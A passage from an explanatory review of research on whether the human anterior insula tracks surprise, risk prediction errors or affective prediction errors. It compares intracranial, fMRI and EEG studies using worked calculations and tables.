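
A response averaged over the whole anterior insula could resemble Region B either because each patch of tissue responds to surprise in general, or because some patches respond only to good surprises and others only to bad ones. Electrodes inside the skull can distinguish these possibilities better than fMRI can. Hoy, Quiroga-Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula*, recorded from ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in both the insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area on the inner wall of the frontal lobe.

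The patients played a timing game. Lights moved around a circle, and the patient tried to press a button when the lights should complete it, one second after the start. Patients won if they pressed the button inside a target zone and lost otherwise. After each trial the software adjusted the width of the zone, so that patients won about 74% of the time in easy blocks and about 20% of the time in hard ones. A loss was therefore surprising only in an easy block.

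Varying the difficulty separates how bad an outcome is from how surprising it is, as a rough calculation shows. Hoy and colleagues scored a win as 1 and a loss as −1. At the average success rates, a patient in an easy block would expect about 0.49, so a win gives a prediction error of +0.51 and a loss gives −1.49. In a hard block the patient would expect about −0.61, so a win gives +1.61 and a loss only −0.39. Four of the patients also received neutral feedback, scored as 0, on 12% of trials. This feedback was worse than expected in an easy block and better than expected in a hard one.

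The researchers then compared three models of the electrical activity between 70 and 150 cycles per second. A signed model placed good and bad errors on one scale. An unsigned model used only the size of the error. An asymmetric model gave good and bad errors separate slopes, so activity at a site could follow one kind, both equally, or both to different degrees. The asymmetric model predicted activity best in both regions, followed by the unsigned model and then the signed model.

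Average activity across the insula rose with better-than-expected results, most strongly about 275 milliseconds after the feedback. It also tended to rise with worse-than-expected results, but less strongly and not to a statistically reliable degree. This uneven response would still violate the odds condition. As the odds of winning improve, wins become less surprising and should produce less activity, while losses become more surprising and should produce more.

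Individual insula sites responded in different ways. Of the 64, 27 followed the size of the error in both directions, 21 followed only positive errors, 6 followed signed errors and 3 followed only negative errors. (The paper gives the last group as 15%, but 3 of 64 is about 5%.) The remaining 7 followed none of these. In total, 54 sites responded in some way to good surprises and 36 to bad ones, but very few responded only to bad ones. Both explanations of the average are therefore partly right, because many sites respond to surprise in either direction and many others respond only to good surprises.

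Neighbouring sites often followed different signals, in line with the mixture of neurons that Gueguen and colleagues proposed. Many sites that seemed to follow negative errors turned out to follow surprise once Hoy and colleagues accounted for their responses to positive errors. A study that includes only bad outcomes, or fits a single straight line through good and bad ones, can easily confuse surprise with negative errors.

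The timing of activity in the two regions also fits the surprise account. After larger errors in either direction, activity in the insula predicted activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex about 75 milliseconds later. Hoy and colleagues say this supports the idea that the insula leads a network that detects important events and adjusts a person's control over their behaviour.

### Why Hoy and Gueguen disagree

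These results conflict with those of Gueguen and colleagues, whose anterior insula sites followed punishment errors more closely than reward errors. Electrode location is probably the best explanation, because most of the electrodes in the study by Hoy and colleagues were in the middle and back of the insula. Experiments on rodents suggest a similar gradient, since stimulating one part of the insula increases signs of liking and stimulating a part further forward seems to have the opposite effect. The counts from the 64 sites are therefore a better guide to the insula as a whole than to its anterior part.

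The mix of site types did not change measurably from front to back, which does not fit this explanation well. But there were so few sites at the front that a real change could easily have been missed.

The tasks differed too. Patients in the timing game had nothing to learn about which option was better, and winning in a hard block took considerable effort. Hoy and colleagues cite evidence that effort strengthens learning from good surprises and weakens learning from bad ones. Their own patients responded more slowly on the trial after an unexpectedly good result, but not reliably after an unexpectedly bad one, as if good surprises mattered more. So did 32 healthy people who had played the game in an earlier study. If the insula responds to whatever matters most in the task, it would respond more strongly to good news in this game and to bad news in a game about avoiding losses. Neither study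 can test that idea, because neither gave the same patients both tasks.

### From surprise to risk

People can often tell in advance how surprised they will probably be. Someone who bets on a coin toss knows that the result will differ from the average payoff whether they win or lose, while someone who bets on a near-certainty expects very little deviation. The risk account proposes that the anterior insula represents both the expected size of this deviation and any error in that expectation.

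The expected deviation is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. For a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the expected value is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The risk prediction error compares the squared reward prediction error with that variance:

risk prediction error = δ² − p(1 − p)

With an 80% chance of winning, the expected variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A win gives a reward prediction error of 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, so the risk prediction error is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A loss gives a reward prediction error of −0.8, which is 0.64 when squared, so the risk prediction error is 0.64 − 0.16 = +0.48. The risk prediction error for a win is negative because the result was closer to the forecast than expected. If the person knows the true odds, the risk prediction errors average to zero in the long run: 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.48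 = 0.

Such an error could teach a person about risk in the same way that a reward prediction error teaches about reward. Write h for the variance the person expects and β for a learning rate:

h ← h + β(δ² − h)

If h is 0.16 and β is 0.25, the loss raises the expected variance to 0.28 and the win lowers it to 0.13. Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts (2008), in *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk*, describe two uses for such an estimate. It can guide choices, because many people and animals care about risk as well as the average payoff. It can also regulate learning, because a large error is much less informative when a gamble's results always vary widely than when they are normally steady.

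Surprise and risk make the same prediction in many experiments, so it helps to see where they part.

| What happens | Reward prediction error | Unsigned error | Risk prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure win | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win at 80% | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Win at 50% | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss at 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss with an 80% chance of winning | −0.8 | 0.8 | +0.48 |
| Win at 20% | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.48 |

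A region that follows either surprise or the risk prediction error should respond equally to the unlikely loss and the unlikely win. The two accounts differ on the 50/50 gamble. Its result is always moderately surprising, but its risk prediction error is always zero, because the squared error and the variance are both 0.25. A region that follows surprise should therefore respond more to this gamble than to a sure win, while one that follows the risk prediction error should respond equally to both.

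### The card game

Preuschoff and colleagues tested the risk account on 19 people with a game that produces two risk prediction errors per round. The player guesses whether the second of two cards, drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 10, will be higher or lower than the first. The player then sees the first card, and the second about seven seconds later. A correct guess wins a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar. The variances and risk prediction errors are four times those of the gamble that pays 1 or 0, because the two outcomes are two dollars apart instead of one.

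Suppose the player guesses "lower" and the first card is a 3. Only two of the nine remaining cards are lower, so the expected result falls to −0.56 dollars, with a variance of 0.69. If the second card is a 2, the player wins against the odds. The reward prediction error is 1.56, and subtracting the variance from its square, 2.42, gives a risk prediction error of +1.73. If the first card had been an 8, a win would have been likely, and the same 2 would have given a risk prediction error of −0.49.

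The first card can also settle the bet. Before it appears, the player expects a variance of 0.41 in what it will reveal. If the player guessed "lower", a 10 guarantees a win, which gives a reward prediction error of +1 and a risk prediction error of +0.59. A 1 guarantees a loss, but the risk prediction error is again +0.59. If the anterior insula follows risk prediction errors, it should respond equally to the best and worst first cards.

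Preuschoff and colleagues therefore looked for activity that formed a U when plotted against the chance of winning. They found it in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain, immediately after the first card. They then checked the same regions after the second card, using data that had played no part in selecting those regions. Activity again rose with the risk prediction error, by a similar amount. In the right insula, the risk prediction error accounted for about 65% of the variation between the average responses at different error levels.

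The researchers found a separate signal, slightly higher and further forward, that followed the risk still to come. It emerged about four seconds after the first card, once they had allowed for the delay in blood flow. The gap between the cards varied too little for them to tell whether this signal starts late or is timed to the arrival of the second card.

The experiment provides good evidence that the anterior insula responds to more than bad outcomes, but it does not separate risk from surprise well. After the first card, the probability of winning is always a multiple of one ninth, so the game never produces a 50/50 gamble, where the two accounts differ most clearly. In trials where the outcome was still uncertain after the first card, the risk prediction error and the squared reward prediction error have a correlation of about 0.96, so a region that followed one would appear to follow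 the other.

One result even favours surprise slightly. When the first card had already decided the outcome, the risk prediction error at the second card was zero, and the average response on these trials did not fit the line through the rest. Preuschoff and colleagues argue that it should not, because without risk there is no risk prediction to get wrong. But a region that tracked surprise would also depart from the line on these trials, because an unsurprising card gives an unsigned error its lowest possible value, whereas zero lies in the middle of the range for risk prediction errors.

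The analysis also pooled results that had the same risk prediction error, such as an unlikely win and an equally unlikely loss. The fitted line therefore can't show whether bad news produced a somewhat larger response than good news, and it is compatible with a partial preference for losses like the one Gueguen and colleagues reported.

### Reward error first, risk error second

To compute the risk prediction error, δ² − p(1 − p), the brain first needs the reward prediction error, δ. If the anterior insula carries out this calculation, a reward prediction error should appear there before the risk prediction error, but fMRI is too slow to check this order.

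In *Temporally organized representations of reward and risk in the human brain*, Man, Cockburn and colleagues (2024) looked for that order with electrodes inside the skull. Ten epilepsy patients played a version of the card game for points, and the researchers pooled recordings from 428 contacts across several brain regions. Each round began with a full deck, so past results had no bearing on the next guess, and the patients' guesses showed no sign that they thought otherwise. This prevented learning across rounds from affecting the comparison. The patients also had to report whether they had won, and they were right 91.5% of the time.

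Man and colleagues tested whether the pattern of activity across a region's electrode contacts, rather than the average, revealed the size of each quantity in a given trial. Caltech's article on the study, *When Does the Brain Process Reward and Risk?*, reports that after the second card, the reward prediction error appeared in the anterior insula before the risk prediction error. The study also found that the anterior insula's code for one kind of error generalised to the other. The researchers had first removed the statistical overlap between the variables, so the link isn't explained simply by large reward errors and large risk errors occurring together. One would expect a shared code in a region that converts one quantity into the other, but the code doesn't prove that the conversion happens there.

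The reward prediction error that Hoy and colleagues found in the anterior insula does not necessarily contradict the result of Rutledge and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Rutledge and colleagues applied their axiomatic test to the region's average response. If activity rises with good news at some sites and with bad news at others, the average can look like a surprise signal even though the pattern across sites still distinguishes a win from a loss. Such a pattern is plausible, since 21 of the 64 sites in the study by Hoy and colleagues tracked only good surprises. Detecting it would require a method that can record from many points in the insula at once.

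### Objective and subjective surprise

All of these calculations use the true odds and the amount of money at stake, but a person may feel more confident than the odds justify or care little about a dollar. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (2025) tried to separate the objective error from the subjective one. It analysed fMRI data from 41 people who learned that different pictures predicted a drop of pleasant, unpleasant or neutral liquid. Depending on the picture, the liquid was certain to come, had a 50% chance of coming, or would not come. On many trials participants rated how pleasant they found the picture, and they rated the outcome after it arrived.

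The pleasant liquids included fruit juice and milk drinks, and the unpleasant ones included salty and bitter solutions. The researchers matched them for each person by asking how hard the person would squeeze a handgrip to get another drop or to avoid one. The pain study by Horing and Büchel didn't allow this comparison because every stimulus was unpleasant. If the anterior insula responds mainly because bad things tend to matter more than good ones, matching the liquids should remove much of the difference between its responses to the pleasant and unpleasant ones.

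The study's "risk prediction error" is an unsigned prediction error. Unlike the quantity that Preuschoff and colleagues measured, it does not subtract the expected variance. The objective version is the absolute difference between the value of the outcome and the expected value of the picture, with a pleasant liquid worth +1, an unpleasant one −1, and a neutral liquid or nothing worth 0. The subjective version is the absolute difference between the ratings of the outcome and the picture.

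The distinction changes what the results mean, because every objective risk prediction error in the strict sense was zero at the moment of the outcome. A region that tracked this quantity would have had nothing to respond to. After a picture that signals a 50% chance of juice, the expected value is 0.5, and the objective error is 0.5 whether the juice comes or not. The variance formula gives zero in both cases, and also after pictures that made the outcome certain.

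The brain did respond, with activity in the middle of the insula preferentially following the objective errors and activity in the anterior insula and neighbouring frontal cortex preferentially following the subjective ones. Participants' pupils also widened more after the uncertain pictures than after the certain ones, whether the liquid was pleasant or unpleasant and whether or not it arrived. These results support surprise as an explanation and count somewhat against the strict risk formula. They don't rule the formula out, because it gives exactly zero only if people believe the stated odds and value every drop equally, and the ratings were collected because people may not do so.

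Even in this study, the anterior insula did not respond in entirely the same way to good and bad news. When the liquid arrived, its activity tracked subjective errors for both pleasant and unpleasant liquids. When the picture appeared, it did so mainly for pictures that predicted something unpleasant. The previous outcome also had a stronger effect on the response to the next picture in the unpleasant case, which the study interprets as a greater readiness to revise predictions about bad things. A region could thus respond to both kinds of surprise at the outcome and still respond more to threats beforehand. Experiments that do not separate the two moments might report a stronger response to bad news in general.

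The subjective measure has its own complication because it is calculated from reports of pleasure or displeasure. Suppose a person rates a picture at 20 for pleasantness and the juice that follows at 45. The subjective error is 25. It is also 25 if no juice comes and the person rates the outcome at −5. The measure treats the two outcomes as equally surprising, but activity that tracks the gap between the ratings could reflect surprise at the outcome, the change in how the person feels, or both.

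## The case that it reflects how an outcome feels

A rating of pleasantness is only a rough measure of surprise, but it reports a feeling directly, and anterior insula activity may reflect the feeling itself. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig made the best-known case for this in a 2009 review, *How do you feel—now?* On Craig's account, signals about the state of the body, such as pain, temperature and heartbeat, arrive at the back of the insula. Areas further forward combine them with what the person sees, wants and remembers, and the front of the insula combines all of this into an awareness of how the person feels at that moment. A loss would then activate the anterior insula because the person notices their heart speeding up or their stomach sinking.

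If the anterior insula reflects how an outcome feels, that would explain why events as different as a burn, an insult and a lost bet can all activate it. This account is less useful for predicting activity in a gambling task. A big win and a big loss could both raise activity, since people feel both strongly, and the account has no formula for how much. To test it, researchers need to measure feelings numerically and compare those measurements with the scans.

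### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists usually place a feeling on two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to alert. Knutson and Srirangarajan (2019), in *Toward a Deep Science of Affect and Motivation*, describe how turning these scales by 45 degrees gives two others, positive arousal (energy, excitement) and negative arousal (tension, anxiety). If v is valence and a is arousal, both measured from a neutral midpoint, then

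positive arousal = (a + v) / √2

negative arousal = (a − v) / √2

Excitement might score 1 on both valence and arousal, which gives a positive arousal of 1.41 and a negative arousal of 0. Anxiety might score −1 on valence and 1 on arousal, which gives a positive arousal of 0 and a negative arousal of 1.41. A region whose activity tracks negative arousal should respond to anxiety but not to excitement, while a region whose activity tracks arousal in general should respond to both.

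Much of the evidence comes from a task in which a cue shows how much money a person could win or lose, and the result follows after a wait. During the wait, activity in the anterior insula rose with the size of both possible gains and possible losses, while activity in the nucleus accumbens rose only with the size of possible gains. But when the result appeared, losses tended to raise anterior insula activity, while gains raised activity elsewhere.

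People whose anterior insula responded more to cues for large losses reported more negative arousal, but also more positive arousal. Knutson and Srirangarajan therefore link the region more closely to general arousal than to negative arousal. This view fits the lesion study in which people with insula damage reported less arousal from both pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

After anterior insula activity rises, people mostly avoid things, which is harder to explain as general arousal. They choose safer investments, decline to buy a product once they see its price, and reject unfair offers. Knutson and Srirangarajan explain this by the balance of activity between two regions. When the anterior insula is active without the nucleus accumbens, the person is probably anxious and inclined to hold back. When both are active, the person is probably excited and inclined to go ahead.

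Most of this work concerns anticipatory affect, what a person feels while waiting for an outcome. Knutson and Srirangarajan distinguish it from anticipated affect, a person's forecast of how they will feel afterwards. The difference matters for outcome feedback because an affective prediction error is how a person feels after an outcome minus how they expected to feel. Calculating it requires the person's forecast, and a scan taken while someone waits nervously doesn't measure that.

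### An equation for happiness

The most exact account of how outcomes change feelings comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. Its first author, Robb Rutledge, had also led the axiomatic test that the anterior insula failed. In the new experiment, 26 people lay in a scanner and made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

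Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each Σ adds up a quantity over all the trials j from the first to the current one, t. The terms are:

- w₀, the person's baseline happiness.
- CR, the certain reward, which is the sure amount if the person took it and zero otherwise.
- EV, the expected value, which is the average payoff of the gamble if the person chose it and zero otherwise.
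- RPE, the gamble's reward prediction error, which is zero if the person took the sure amount.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃, the weights, which set how many points of happiness each pound adds.
- γ, the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the effect of older trials.

The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a pound won just now. The factor varied a good deal between people, with a standard deviation of 0.30. On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47).

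All three weights were positive, and the weight on the prediction error was larger than the weight on the expected value. Getting nothing from a gamble can therefore lower or raise happiness, depending on what the other possible outcome was. Suppose the weights are 4 points per pound for expected value and 7 for prediction error (made-up numbers). If the gamble offered £2 or nothing, the expected value was £1 and the prediction error is −£1, so happiness changes by 4 − 7 = −3 points. If the gamble threatened a £2 loss or nothing, the signs reverse and happiness rises by 3 points.

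Total earnings mattered little to participants' happiness. They began with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change too small to be reliable.

If errors drive happiness, happiness should rise with the reward and fall with the expectation once the result appears. Expectation also raises happiness at the moment of choice, which could hide its later negative effect. To separate these effects, the researchers brought back 21 of the original participants for a version that hid the results of about half the gambles. Choosing a promising gamble raised happiness even when the result stayed hidden. When people did see the result, happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expectation.

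The behavioural finding also held in a phone game that 18,420 unpaid people played for points, giving more than 200,000 happiness ratings. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. *Temporal course of real-world emotion is more strongly linked to prediction error* (2020) applied a similar equation to students who had received exam grades, and reported that their emotions depended more on the gap between the grade and what they had expected than on the grade itself.

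Later work complicates the idea that people's feelings follow *reward* prediction errors. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a learning task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Happiness followed the error in the predicted chance of winning, but not the reward prediction error. If someone thinks an option wins 60% of the time, a win gives a probability error of 0.4 whether the prize is large or small. Participants needed the probability error to learn which option to choose, but could learn nothing about that from the size of the prize.

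A single disappointment may also be too small to produce a specific emotion. A 2026 conference abstract, *Negative reward prediction errors shift mood but do not selectively drive frustration*, reports that mood changed reliably over whole blocks of trials, but individual negative prediction errors did not selectively produce frustration or sadness. If these preliminary findings hold, a scan timed to one disappointing result could miss the feeling that a run of them creates.

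### What the insula did when people rated their happiness

Rutledge and colleagues tested whether brain activity at two moments in the task was related to reported happiness, using the 24 participants who had kept still enough in the scanner. When choices and results appeared on the screen, activity in the ventral striatum predicted how happy people would later say they were. When the question about happiness appeared, striatal activity was unrelated to the answer, but activity in the right anterior insula was higher the happier people said they were. People could not move the slider to answer for another five seconds, so the movement cannot explain the insula result.

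The peak was in the lower part of the insula, which fits the evidence linking the lower front part to emotion. The insula's link with momentary happiness was about as strong in people who were satisfied with their lives as in people who were not, so the link seems to concern how people feel at the moment.

The anterior insula was more active when people were happier. This counts against the view that it signals only losses or distress, because it should then have been less active. General arousal could still explain the result if the happier moments were also more exciting. Participants rated only their happiness, so the ratings can't show whether those moments were more exciting.

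The result also doesn't support interpreting the insula's response to feedback as an affective prediction error. Insula activity tracked happiness while people considered how they felt, after the last result had disappeared from the screen. It tracked the level of happiness, not the difference between actual and expected happiness, and nobody had asked participants how happy they expected to be. The question itself may also have affected insula activity, since answering it involves looking inward, which is the anterior insula's role in Craig's account.

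According to the happiness equation, activity in a region that followed happiness should jump at feedback when the result is better than expected and drop when it is worse, because the latest prediction error has its full weight (γ⁰ is 1). Gueguen and colleagues recorded close to the reverse on loss trials, with more activity in the anterior insula when patients lost a euro than when they avoided the loss. The region could still follow happiness if it responded to the loss first and reflected the person's overall mood several seconds later, but then the outcome response and the feeling would be two separate signals.

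Even in the striatum, the link between event and feeling is incomplete. Rutledge and colleagues tested whether events change happiness by changing striatal activity, and found no significant evidence of this mediation. They suggest that it might appear only in tasks where people learn from their errors.

### Measuring expected and actual feelings

Measuring an affective prediction error directly requires asking people to forecast their feelings. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall did this in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior* (2021), in four experiments with 1,016 people. Three of the experiments used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so people who reject an offer give up money to punish the proposer.

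Before each offer, participants said how much they expected to receive. They then clicked on a square grid to show how they expected to feel, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. After seeing the offer, they clicked again to show how they actually felt, and then made their choice. The valence and arousal prediction errors are the actual position minus the expected one on each axis. The reward prediction error is the offer minus the amount the person expected.

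These errors can differ. Suppose someone correctly predicts an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, so the reward prediction error is zero. If the person expected to mind only a little (−20 on a scale of pleasantness) but feels insulted (−90), the valence prediction error is −70. *How do emotions and reward guide social decisions?*, an account of the work for general readers, reports that feelings influenced rejections even when people had guessed the amount correctly.

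In the first experiment, with 364 people, participants punished more when they received less than expected (a reward error), felt worse than expected (a valence error), or felt more aroused than expected (an arousal error). Valence errors had a stronger effect than reward errors. A second experiment confirmed this and checked that the order of the questions had not weakened the effect of reward. In the third, 73 people played a laboratory game in which some pairs of options paid the participant the same amount. Valence errors still predicted punishment, though no more strongly than reward errors, and arousal errors did not predict it.

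The last experiment compared 205 healthy people with 146 whose questionnaire answers put them at risk of depression. The at-risk group relied on reward errors about as much as the healthy group did, but relied less on valence errors and not detectably on arousal errors. If affective prediction errors were just a noisier measure of reward prediction errors, it would be hard to explain why depression is associated with a change in only the affective ones.

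Still, valence and reward errors are closely related, with a within-person correlation of 0.80 in the first experiment. Statistical models can separate quantities that overlap this much, given enough data, but a brain region whose activity tracks one will usually appear to track the other.

### Evidence from the scalp and the scanner

None of those four experiments recorded brain activity. In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from the scalp while people learned how a partner would treat them. Reward prediction errors mainly affected the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage that begins roughly a quarter of a second after feedback. Affective prediction errors were more consistently related to the P3b, a later positive wave. The P3b was also related to people's next choice. Affective errors were associated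 with choices mainly while people still knew little about their partner.

The two signals may not be fully independent. *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding* reports another EEG experiment, in which an early response to feedback grew with the prediction error in a neutral setting, but not reliably in a pleasant or unpleasant one. Feelings could therefore alter the brain's response to reward as well as produce a response of their own. Neither experiment reveals much about the insula, because scalp electrodes pick up mixed activity from many regions and the insula lies deep in a fold.

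In *Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used fMRI to scan 43 people playing a similar Ultimatum Game. The anterior insula on both sides was more active when people dealt with the emotions an offer produced than when they dealt with the reward, while part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern.

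The comparison was between experiencing an emotion and experiencing a reward. It did not test whether insula activity grew as feelings departed further from the forecast, so it does not establish an affective prediction error in the insula. Reporting an emotion also requires introspection, as the happiness question did. The locations are another reason for caution, because in the 2024 preprint Xu and colleagues list a peak in the left insula that is closer to the middle than to the front.

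When the researchers did analyse the errors, the results were mixed. They trained a program to identify from patterns of brain activity whether a prediction error had come before a rejection or an acceptance. It was right 72% of the time for reward errors, partly based on activity in the right *posterior* insula, but no better than chance for affective errors. A second method successfully estimated the size of both kinds of error from activity across the whole brain, using dissimilar patterns for the two. This is some evidence that the brain distinguishes reward errors from affective errors, but it doesn't show that the anterior insula represents affective errors.

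An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing errors and feelings in the insula. In *Computational substrates of norms and their violations during social exchange* (2013), people got used to either high or low offers in the Ultimatum Game, and the offers then shifted without warning. The norm prediction error was the gap between an offer and what a person with that history should expect. Activity in the anterior insula and ventral striatum tracked both this error and the error in the expected variance of offers, which is a kind of risk prediction error. People's reported feelings correlated with the norm errors. In the insula and elsewhere, brain activity associated with these feelings partly overlapped with activity associated with the errors.

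### Which error drives punishment

Reward and affective errors both predicted punishment in Xu and colleagues' study and in the 2021 experiments, but the results differ on which matters more. In the scanner study, reward errors had the larger effect, with a coefficient of −3.93 against −1.54 for valence errors, and this held for both men and women. In the online Ultimatum Games, valence errors had the larger effect among healthy people.

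Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers compare the effects. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall expressed each error relative to how much it typically varied, so that money and feelings were on a common scale. On that scale, a quantity that varies more in a given experiment gets a larger coefficient even if people are equally sensitive to it, so offers that depart further from what people expect will make reward look more important. The people and settings also differed. The online players were judging splits of a dollar at home, where being treated badly may have mattered more than the few cents involved.

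The laboratory game's result fell between the other two, with no reliable difference between the errors. The order of importance therefore seems to depend on the task. That weakens any general claim that feelings drive social choices more than money does, but not the claim that feelings have some influence beyond that of money.

### Whether the error matters or only the feeling

A more basic criticism is that the affective prediction error may explain nothing about people's choices beyond what the feeling itself explains. If F is how pleasant a person feels after an offer and E is how pleasant they expected to feel, the error is F − E. Choices should depend on both F and E, with opposite signs, if people act on the error, but only on F if they act on how they feel.

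Vollberg and Cikara reanalysed the data from the 2021 experiments and found that F, the feeling after the offer, predicted choices better than the error did. The original study had included a check that seemed to answer this objection. It added the expected feeling to the model alongside the error, and the error still predicted punishment. Some algebra shows why this doesn't settle the matter. If b is the weight on the error and c is the weight on the expected feeling, then

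b(F − E) + cE = bF + (c − b)E

If only the feeling matters, the weight on E on the right-hand side is zero, so c equals b. But b is still large, so the error looks important even though people are ignoring their forecasts. Rutledge and colleagues tested their happiness equation more strictly, by checking that happiness fell as the expectation rose, as well as rising with the reward.

Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, in *Emotion and prediction errors* (2025), raised the same problem about the EEG study. When a model included both reward errors and reward outcomes, both predicted behaviour, but when it included both valence errors and felt valence, only felt valence did. They also noticed that the size of the valence error predicted the P3b but its direction did not, which fits the surprise account, applied to feelings instead of money.

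The feeling may explain behaviour better than the error does because it already includes a prediction error. By the happiness equation, someone who expected a lot and got little feels worse than someone who expected little and got the same. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* makes the related argument that reward prediction errors trigger emotions. Subtracting the expected feeling would then count the disappointment twice. Vollberg and colleagues accept that outcome ratings may include both the prediction and the departure from it, so their criticism leaves room for expectations to shape behaviour. But the criticism does count against treating the subtraction as a separate signal that people use.

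If affective prediction errors worked like reward prediction errors, they should also shrink as people learn. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) tested this by reanalysing data from 4,607 people and running four new experiments with 1,806. The errors did shrink, and the improvement carried over to a similar task, but people who had practised without rating their feelings did not show the same decrease. The decrease also did not track people's choices. Reward prediction errors can drive learning in animals that never report anything, so the parallel between the two kinds of error is rather loose.

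### Guilt, embarrassment and pride

Another way to study the feeling is to keep the outcome the same and change what it means to the person. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues had people choose between safe amounts and lotteries, either for themselves alone or for both themselves and a partner. On other trials the partner chose for both. Participants were less happy after a poor result for the partner when their own choice had caused it than when the partner's choice had.

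Activity in part of the left anterior insula followed the same pattern: it was higher after the partner's poor result if the participant was responsible. The partner did equally badly in both cases, so the amount of money lost cannot explain the difference, which makes the design a good test of the feeling account. The effect was weak, however. It covered only 22 voxels and passed the significance threshold only when the researchers limited the search to the left anterior insula. Gädeke and colleagues defended this step by noting that they took the region's boundaries from an independent anatomical map. A reviewer still objected that the test looked circular, because earlier steps of the analysis had already pointed to the insula.

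It is also uncertain whether the feeling was guilt. Participants rated only their happiness, and Gädeke and colleagues acknowledge that they might have felt empathy or a sense of failure instead. A version of the happiness equation that included the partner's prediction errors described the ratings well. The insula was involved in the bad feeling, but activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, tracked the errors that helped to produce it.

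An experiment at the University of Lübeck tested how people respond to feedback about their own abilities. In a scanner, 39 people estimated things like the weights of animals and received made-up scores for their accuracy. Before each estimate, they said how well they expected to do. On average, activity around the insula rose with the gap between the expected score and the one they received, whether the score was better or worse than expected. No region of the brain was reliably more active for worse scores than for better ones.

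The average doesn't show how people differed. In those who said the task had embarrassed them more, or who felt less pride, the right dorsal anterior insula responded more strongly to disappointing scores relative to pleasing ones. They also tended to lower their opinion of their own ability more after bad scores than they raised it after good ones. The direction of the insula's response therefore seems to depend partly on what the feedback means to the person. If so, whether the region responds more to good or bad news could vary between groups of volunteers who care about different things.

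This comparison was between people, who rated their embarrassment and pride for the task as a whole, so it can't show that the insula responded more on the particular trials that embarrassed someone. It also doesn't show which came first, since feeling embarrassed could make bad scores more striking, and paying attention to bad scores could make the task more embarrassing.

### What would show an affective error in the insula

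To show an affective reward prediction error in the anterior insula, a study would have to find that activity at feedback changes in one direction with how the person feels and in the opposite direction with how they expected to feel. This pattern would have to remain after controlling for the reward prediction error, the size of the surprise and the person's arousal. None of the studies of happiness, fairness, guilt or ability has shown this in the insula.

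The closest result comes from the experiment with pleasant and unpleasant liquids, in which anterior insula activity tracked the difference between people's ratings of a picture and of what came after it. But that difference was unsigned, meaning it didn't distinguish whether what came after was rated higher or lower than the picture. Also, a rating of how much someone likes a picture is not a forecast of how they will feel a few seconds later.

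There is good evidence that feelings depend on prediction errors and reasonable evidence that the anterior insula is active when people attend to their feelings. Even together, these findings do not show that the insula computes the difference between an expected feeling and an actual one. It could receive a signal about the feeling that other regions have already adjusted for expectation, or its activity could follow the arousal that comes with any outcome people care about. Asking people for a forecast before each result, while recording from inside the insula, would help distinguish these possibilities.

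## What a single insula response reveals about an outcome

If a person's anterior insula becomes more active when they see the result of a bet, how much an observer can conclude about that result depends on which account of the region is right and how often each kind of result occurs.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a gamble wins or loses £1 at odds the player knows. With an 80% chance of winning, the average payoff is £0.60, so a win is £0.40 better than expected and a loss is £1.60 worse. With a 20% chance, a win is £1.60 better and a loss is £0.40 worse. The table shows the quantity that insula activity should track under each account. The happiness figures come from the happiness equation with made-up weights (4 points per pound of expected value, 7 per pound of prediction error) and ignore earlier trials. Arousal has no such formula, so that column assumes that good and bad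 news are equally arousing.

| Event | Worse than expected (£) | Surprise (£) | Risk prediction error (£²) | Happiness (points) | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising gain | −1.60 | 1.60 | +1.92 | +8.8 | high |
| Surprising loss | +1.60 | 1.60 | +1.92 | −8.8 | high |
| Expected gain | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.48 | +5.2 | lower |
| Expected loss | +0.40 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −5.2 | lower |

The first two rows are the most useful. More activity after the surprising loss than after the surprising gain favours the worse-than-expected account, and the reverse favours happiness. Equal activity fits surprise, risk or arousal, which all predict the same order across the four events.

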